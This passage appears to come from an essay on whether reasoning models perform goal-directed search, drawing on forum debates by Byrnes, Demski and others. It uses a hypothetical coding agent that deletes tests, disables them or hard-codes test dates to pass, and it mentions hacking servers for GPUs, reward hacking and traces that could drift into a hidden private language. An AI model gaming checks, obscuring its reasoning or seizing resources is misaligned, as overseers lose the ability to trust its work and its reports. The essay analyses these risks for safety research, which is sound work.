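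*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* gives a reason to doubt that training would produce much search of this kind. A short program that searches for a good policy can replace a long description of that policy, but the search uses computation and memory that the network could have spent running a better policy directly. The post argues that training doesn't favour short programs strongly enough to make up for this. Its conclusion covers only search inside the network, and it allows that training might still select for control or goal-directed behaviour. The argument is weaker for written search, because a model can use more computation by writing a longer trace, while a single pass has a fixed amount.

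On the learned-style reading, the agent fixes the program through something like Kambhampati's approximate retrieval. It has seen many failing tests and repairs, and writing the trace helps it retrieve similar ones. Passing the tests was an objective for the developers who set the reward, but the agent need not represent that objective. A longer trace might supply a useful cue without making the agent compare more outcomes. If training rewarded special rules for test dates, the agent might add them out of habit, even after writing several paragraphs about a proper repair.

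A new obstacle would help distinguish these agents. Suppose the developers make the test files read-only, in a way the agent has never encountered. An agent acting from habit might keep trying to delete the tests, or give up. An agent searching for any way to stop the failures might change the settings so that the two tests never run. This behavior would still not show where the search took place, and a learned pattern broad enough to cover the new obstacle would produce the same behavior.

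### Whether long reasoning turns a weak model into a strong optimizer

In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue on an AI safety forum, one participant considers what would follow if o1-style reasoning let language models plan around obstacles they had never encountered. A second algorithm would then be running on top of the network, and we couldn't use what we know about how transformers generalize to predict how that algorithm would generalize. On this view, a network that is weak on its own could be a strong optimizer while working on a task.

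The argument depends on five assumptions: a single forward pass is weak, generating text allows a longer computation, this computation searches for outcomes that serve the goal, the model's evaluations are good enough for more search to help, and the goal stays fixed.

A single forward pass is probably weak at comparing long plans, because each dependent step uses up layers. But good learned judgement can make up for a lack of search. Matt, the other participant in the dialogue, points out that a chess program with excellent learned evaluations wins more reliably than one with crude evaluations, even if both search in the same way. Reinforcement learning could similarly make a reasoning model better at achieving goals by improving its individual steps, without adding search.

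The theorems about written steps support the claim that text lets a model carry out a longer computation, but they don't show that the computation is a search. The evidence on that is mixed. Small models trained on Countdown do search, but most of what larger models write after their first answer only confirms that answer.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that today's models rely much on search for outcomes. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) argues that in practice an AI can find impressive actions only by searching for ones that achieve its goals or by imitating people who already know what to do. He thinks language models get almost all their abilities from imitation, through pretraining on human text. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* calls the later reinforcement learning a "thin layer" of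 consequentialism.

One commenter on Byrnes's essay said that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so evidence that pretraining matters most may soon be out of date. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* cites reasoning models' better performance than GPT-4.5 with fewer parameters as a sign that they do more than simulate a human character. That may be right, but the extra ability could come from better retrieval or more reliable steps as well as from search.

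The quality of the model's evaluations may matter most. Suppose a weak coding agent finds a correct repair on 5% of its attempts. If it can always tell correct repairs from wrong ones, 50 independent attempts give it a 92% chance of success. If its check also accepts 2% of wrong repairs, only 72% of the repairs it accepts will be correct, and if the check accepts 20% of wrong repairs, only 21% will be. Trying more repairs doesn't raise these percentages, because more attempts also produce more wrong repairs that pass. In the library program, special rules for the test dates are wrong repairs that pass, so more search would make this agent better at passing tests without making the fees correct.

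The agent's goal may also change, because agents can drift from their instructions over a long task. Hägele and colleagues found that errors were more incoherent in longer traces. Running tests may help, because each failure reminds the agent what the user asked for. So the argument is most convincing for programming and for mathematics with formal proofs, where a quick, reliable check can guide many attempts. It is less convincing for tasks like planning a city's transport, where the model must rely on its own judgment of each option for a long time.

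### Harm without search

Even if a model's trace is only a learned style, the model could still competently pursue a harmful goal. *Malign generalization without internal search* describes an agent that lands a spacecraft using different rules of thumb for different situations. If the landing pad is always red in training, the agent's rules may depend on where the red ground is. On a new map, it could then steer skilfully to the wrong place without comparing any plans. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, but acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

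The agent might delete the library's tests after an hour of comparing plans, or because deleting them earned a reward in training. The effect on the library is the same, but the cause matters for predicting what the agent will do elsewhere. Developers can look for a habit by testing the agent in situations like those it trained on, but a search can combine things the agent knows into a plan that no test included. Habits can also fail in odd ways when conditions change. For example, ants following simple rules sometimes walk in a circle until they die, which would be hard to predict from the rules.

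### Goals limited to a task or a context

An agent can search hard for the answer to a task without pursuing any goal beyond it. A program that looks for a way to make 24 from 4, 6 and 8 has no use for money or influence, because its options are all arithmetic. Byrnes, who expects advanced AI to be ruthless by default, is happy for ruthless optimizers to play chess or design chips. They are safe largely because they search a narrow set of options.

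A coding agent has far more options. Its goal may end when the tests pass, but before then it could read passwords, change other people's files or use a computer without permission. The agents in the 2026 incidents mentioned earlier were pursuing only a test score. A goal limited to one task makes an agent less likely to plan for what happens afterwards, but it doesn't limit the means the agent uses during the task.

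Matt believes that an agent can be consequentialist in one domain and not in another. A system might choose chess moves by looking ahead but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard. He imagines an AI that carries out a six-month machine-learning project but never hacks into a server for more GPUs, although it knows how. Taking over servers isn't among the strategies it has learned to consider, which is different from considering the hack and rejecting it because of a rule.

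The other participant thinks such a limit would be fragile. During a research project, the AI must constantly notice what it lacks, look for a source, and try another route if the first fails. An AI that had learned this pattern in thousands of situations should also apply it to a shortage of processors. The participant expects a truly novel project to contain at least ten parts that resemble the training data less than the plan to obtain processors does.

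Matt replies that what a language model can recall depends on the context. Some models can name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but can't name Tom Cruise as her son. Matt expects the strategies a model considers to depend on context in the same way. The participants eventually agree that a single trigger word could probably switch a model from planning to a simple reflex, but they don't settle what would happen with longer and more complex behaviour.

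This disagreement matters in practice for the library's agent. Suppose its developers train it not to delete tests, and it stops doing so. The training may have taught it to judge that option as bad, or only made the option less likely to occur to it. In the second case, if each new idea has a 1% chance of being "delete the tests", the idea will come up in about 10% of searches of 10 options and about 63% of searches of 100. An agent that looks safe with a small reasoning budget could therefore delete tests with a large one. An agent that had learned to judge the option as bad would reject it each time it came up.

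Matt's view better fits the evidence on today's models, which use search inconsistently. For example, whether a distilled model reasons carefully can depend on the first word of its trace. But developers are training agents on an increasingly wide range of tasks, which, by Hubinger and colleagues' reasoning, favours a general method over many separate habits.

### Demski's argument about o1

In *o1 is a bad idea*, Demski (2024) connects the shift to reasoning models with a loss of safety and readability. He thinks GPT-4 is roughly doing what it appears to be doing. When someone asks it for a plan to cure cancer, it doesn't suggest killing everyone who could get cancer, because it has absorbed ordinary human concepts from text. These concepts are good enough for much useful work, but he warns that they aren't robust to strong optimization. Training that rewards results subjects them to stronger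 optimization, so it matters more that the reward captures exactly what people want.

He also argues that GPT-4's written reasoning shows, in a weak sense, how it reached its answer. Nobody trained GPT-4 to prompt itself cleverly, so if its reasoning helps, it probably helps because of what the words mean. The training of o1 rewards anything in the written reasoning that leads to better answers. This could improve the reasoning itself, or it could teach the model phrases that affect the network in ways a reader can't see and, at the extreme, lead it to develop a private language.

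Demski's contrast with earlier models seems too sharp. Gemma 2 9B usually ignored errors planted in its steps on school word problems, so its text was a poor guide to how it reached its answers, even though nobody had trained it the way he describes. R1-Zero's mixed-language traces and the maze experiments better support his point about rewards.

Some of those who replied to Demski were more hopeful. One thought that models which reason out loud could be safer than the alternatives if their traces stayed faithful under training, and Demski agreed that this was worth pursuing. Another ranked four kinds of system from safest to least safe:

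1. ordinary language models with a little reinforcement learning and a lot of surrounding software;
2. models trained to write long traces, with measures to keep the traces faithful;
3. the same without those measures, so that the traces turn into a private jargon;
4. models that reason in activations without having to pass through text.

The commenter expected capability to increase in the same order and predicted that companies would move down the list. The commenter thought readable reasoning would let developers notice when training had given a model bad goals, though it wouldn't give the model good ones.

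Others suggested rewarding each step of the reasoning as well as the answer. Demski doubted that rewarding readable steps would be enough, because a readable sentence can still contain a hidden pattern that affects the network. He preferred to paraphrase the trace and reward the model only if the new version still helped. This works only if paraphrasing changes the wording enough to remove hidden patterns while keeping the meaning. If so, it could also help distinguish between the readings of a trace, since a search that depends on what the words mean should still work after paraphrasing.

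Another commenter argued that o1 couldn't easily abandon ordinary language, because it relies on its pretraining to choose a promising next step when it backtracks. A new language for mathematics might also stay readable if a program had to verify the proofs. Someone else replied that Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture is written in something like mathematical English but is very hard to understand.

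The longest exchange was about whether this kind of training encourages a model to seek power as a means to its goal. One commenter thought extreme power-seeking would require training with very rare rewards, perhaps one for a year's work, which would be far too expensive. They added that chess programs have been superhuman for years without trying to gain power in the world. Demski replied that everything useful for winning at chess is on the board, whereas language models deal with the real world, so similar skill there could be dangerous. Another commenter was reassured that o1's training seemed to reward answers to questions rather than actions. That is less reassuring now that developers train models on long tasks with tools, where an action such as deleting a test can earn the reward directly.
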